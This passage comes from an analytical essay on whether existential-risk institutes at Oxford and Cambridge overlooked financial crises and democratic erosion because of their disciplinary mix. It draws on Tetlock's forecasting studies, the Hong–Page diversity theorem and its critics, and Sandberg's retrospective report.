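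The donor explanation may fit the later period better, since Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, had strong views about which causes mattered. But it also funded the review by Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp, which criticises the dominance of AI research, so at least by then it was willing to fund the field's critics.

The remaining explanation is that researchers had little contact with history and political science. This was broadly true at Oxford until 2017, when Dafoe, a political scientist, started a programme on the governance of AI. Sandberg says it grew into the institute's largest team before becoming an independent organisation in 2021. AI was already the institute's priority, and the team mostly studied how governments and companies would handle it, including competition between the United States and China. If training determined what people noticed, the team should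 have turned to elections, populism and great-power rivalry in general.

### Economists in the field

The economists did much the same, and none of them made banking crises his main subject. Robin Hanson, an associate of the Oxford institute from its early years, wrote about prediction markets and an economy of uploaded human minds. Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne studied which jobs machines could take over and published the well-known estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk. Philip Trammell worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner on economic growth and existential risk.

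Economists outside the institute who wrote about catastrophe also tended to adopt the field's list of dangers. In the documents that Jehn and colleagues review, Ilan Noy and Tomáš Uher discuss economists' views on supervolcanoes, pandemics, solar flares and AI, and Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how to regulate transformative technologies. These are reasonable subjects for economists, but they show that including economists doesn't guarantee that the field will study financial crises.

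The best example on the other side is Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician. His book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021) argues that populism and authoritarianism are risk factors for catastrophe because they make decisions worse, a connection that the Oxford institute had largely not examined. But Jehn and colleagues found that the book shared hardly any references with the rest of the field's literature, though faulty database records can also produce this result. Leigh also had long experience of elected office, which may have mattered more than his economics.

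Most economists in 2005 were no better prepared for the crisis than the philosophers were. If one in ten had taken the danger of a banking collapse seriously, an institute that hired three economists at random would have had only a

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

chance of getting at least one of them. It would have been cheaper and more reliable to ask an economist to collect the warnings that others in the profession had already given.

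The gaps in the literature also don't correspond well to disciplines. Jehn and colleagues found no documents that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk, and nuclear war didn't form its own cluster. They also found surprisingly little work on ecosystem collapse, a subject for biologists. They suggest that nuclear war and ecosystems had large research communities before the field existed, so specialists didn't need the new terms. This explanation also fits banks and democracy, and it doesn't depend on which disciplines researchers trained in.

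### Oxford and Cambridge

If the field missed these disruptions because its mix of disciplines was too narrow, the Cambridge centre, which had lawyers and ecologists, should have taken up the neglected subjects before Oxford did.

| Subject | Oxford | Cambridge | Who was earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Insurance models, 2013–2016 | Mostly sustainable investment, from about 2019 | Oxford |
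| Information | Report on malicious uses of AI, 2018, with Cambridge and others | The same report; epistemic security, 2020 | Cambridge, on social media |
| Democracy | Caplan's chapter in the 2008 book; AI governance from 2017 | Poor governance as a source of risk, without a chapter on democracy, in the 2023 book | Oxford on totalitarianism, neither on ordinary backsliding |

The 2018 report, which grew out of a 2017 Oxford workshop, warned that AI could make surveillance and tailored propaganda much cheaper, but it was more about future uses of AI than the political effects of existing social media. Cambridge deserves the credit for studying how a misinformed public might respond in an emergency. However, that study's lead author, Elizabeth Seger, and her co-author Avin both trained in the philosophy of science, so the clearest case in which Cambridge was ahead gives little support to the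 idea that philosophers were the obstacle.

Work at Cambridge did more to change how researchers think about risk. Several people there studied vulnerability, how shocks spread between systems, and the collapse of past societies. This is close to what the critics wanted, and a wider mix of training may well have helped. It still didn't lead to early research on banks or the erosion of democracy.

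The comparison between the Oxford and Cambridge institutes is weak evidence. Cambridge's centre had few researchers before about 2015, so the two can't be compared for the years before the financial crisis. They also weren't independent of each other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the Oxford institute before becoming founding executive director at Cambridge, and Sandberg calls the two "sibling institutes".

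The University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, which is part of the business school and works closely with insurers, has published detailed scenarios of financial crises, including a worldwide property crash. Its staff had relevant training, but they also had a different job, since their sponsors wanted to know what such a crash would cost. Cambridge's existential-risk centre had no such reason to study the question.

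### What makes a good forecaster

The psychologist Philip Tetlock carried out the largest study of whether training helps people foresee political and economic events. Between the mid-1980s and 2003 he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on such matters for a living. He analysed the forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth staying about the same, rising or falling. They answered questions both within and outside their own specialism.

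On average, the participants barely outperformed someone who gives every outcome the same chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, although both did better than students who had read only a short briefing. Economists, political scientists, historians and journalists were almost equally accurate.

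Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide forecasters into hedgehogs, who explained events with one grand theory and were confident in it, and foxes, who combined ideas from several sources and changed their minds more readily. The foxes made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, apparently because they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit their theory.

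An existential-risk institute should therefore expect little benefit from hiring economists for their accuracy, and hiring confident ones could make its forecasts worse. Existential-risk researchers are hard to place on Tetlock's scale. Like hedgehogs, people who judge everything by its effect on humanity's long-term future have one very big idea. But Bostrom and Ord also wrote about how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right, which is a foxlike concern.

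Tetlock also found a drawback to open-mindedness. When he asked participants to imagine in detail how various outcomes could happen, many raised their estimates so much that the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. Researchers who rely heavily on imagined scenarios could easily make the same mistake.

Tetlock chose the questions in his study, so his results, like those of the Persuasion Tournament, provide little evidence about who is best at coming up with questions. An economist may be no better than a philosopher at estimating the probability of a recession, but far more likely to ask what happens when banks can't renew their overnight loans. The critics mainly accuse the field of failing to ask such questions.

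### A theorem about mixed groups

Cremer and Kemp cited the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in support of a more varied field. In a paper of 2004, Hong and Page described a group looking for the best solution to a problem. Let *V*(*x*) be the quality of a solution *x*, and let φ(*x*) be the solution a member reaches when starting from *x*. The main assumptions are:

- Nobody makes things worse, so *V*(φ(*x*)) is at least *V*(*x*).
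- Nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, some possible member could improve on it.

Under these conditions, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a randomly chosen group will outperform a group of the same size containing the best individual problem-solvers. The best performers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. A random group is more likely to include someone who can make progress when the others are stuck.

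Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They gave each of 2,000 points on a circle a random value up to 100, and group members searched for high values by checking points at fixed distances ahead. A member with the steps 1, 5 and 9, for example, checked the points one, five and nine places ahead and moved whenever the value was higher. Groups of ten members chosen at random reached an average of about 94.5, while groups of the ten best individuals reached about 92.6.

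In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the paper's theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once repaired. A big enough random group will almost certainly include someone who can help at each sticking point, because the assumptions guarantee that such people exist. A big enough pool will also contain many copies of the best problem-solver, so the "best" group consists of people who all get stuck at the same points. The result follows almost immediately from these two facts and has nothing to do with differences between real people. She thought the simulation showed the value of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

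The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that variety, not randomness, explains the simulation's result. The same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation with less random landscapes, in which nearby points have similar values, and found that the best individuals could come out ahead. Real problems usually have some structure too, and skill at one often carries over to similar ones.

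Thompson's criticism is a strong objection to using the theorem as evidence about universities or institutes. The model is still useful for seeing when variety would not help, because everyone in it agrees on *V*. If an economist proposes a study of bank runs, the group moves to that topic only if the other members see it as an improvement. They may not see it that way in an institute where everyone ranks topics by their direct effect on extinction. The economist then either gives up the idea or works on AI. Hiring from more disciplines changes what people can suggest, but it has much less effect if the group still judges suggestions the same way.

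This explanation fits what happened at Oxford better than a simple shortage of disciplines does. It also suggests a more practical remedy than balancing the staff across disciplines. An institute could give a few people time and money to study subjects it usually ranks low, and ask them to report what they find.

### The insiders' account

In his final report on the Oxford institute, Sandberg says he is proudest of its long-term perspective, because its researchers wrote about subjects before they became fashionable and kept going until others joined them. He also thinks the team's varied backgrounds and disciplines were valuable.

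Sandberg's report lists three problems under "Where we failed", all to do with running the institute. The institute invested too little in its relationship with the university, misjudged how other departments would take its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. In a comment on the forum copy, Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that the breakdown wasn't one-sided, and predicted that Bostrom's handling of the faculty was the biggest cause of the closure.

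None of the five disruptions appears among the failures. The financial crisis comes up once, as background to the insurance project. Sandberg mentions language models in passing, and says Drexler's 2019 report anticipated many later developments. He refers to nuclear war only in asides, and doesn't discuss social media's political effects or democratic backsliding. One explanation is that the institute had deliberately left these subjects to others, so its members didn't regard missing them as a failure. But a blind spot would also explain the omissions, and Sandberg gives no reasons for them that would help decide between the two explanations.

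Sandberg came closer to the critics' view in more personal reflections, which a reader posted below the report. He wrote that the institute's intellectual failing, if it had one, was probably that it developed "a shared model of the world and future" that needed more constant challenge. He hoped for more organisations like it that didn't think alike, and named the Cambridge centre as one. A shared model is a different problem from a shortage of economists, because people from any discipline can adopt it once they join.
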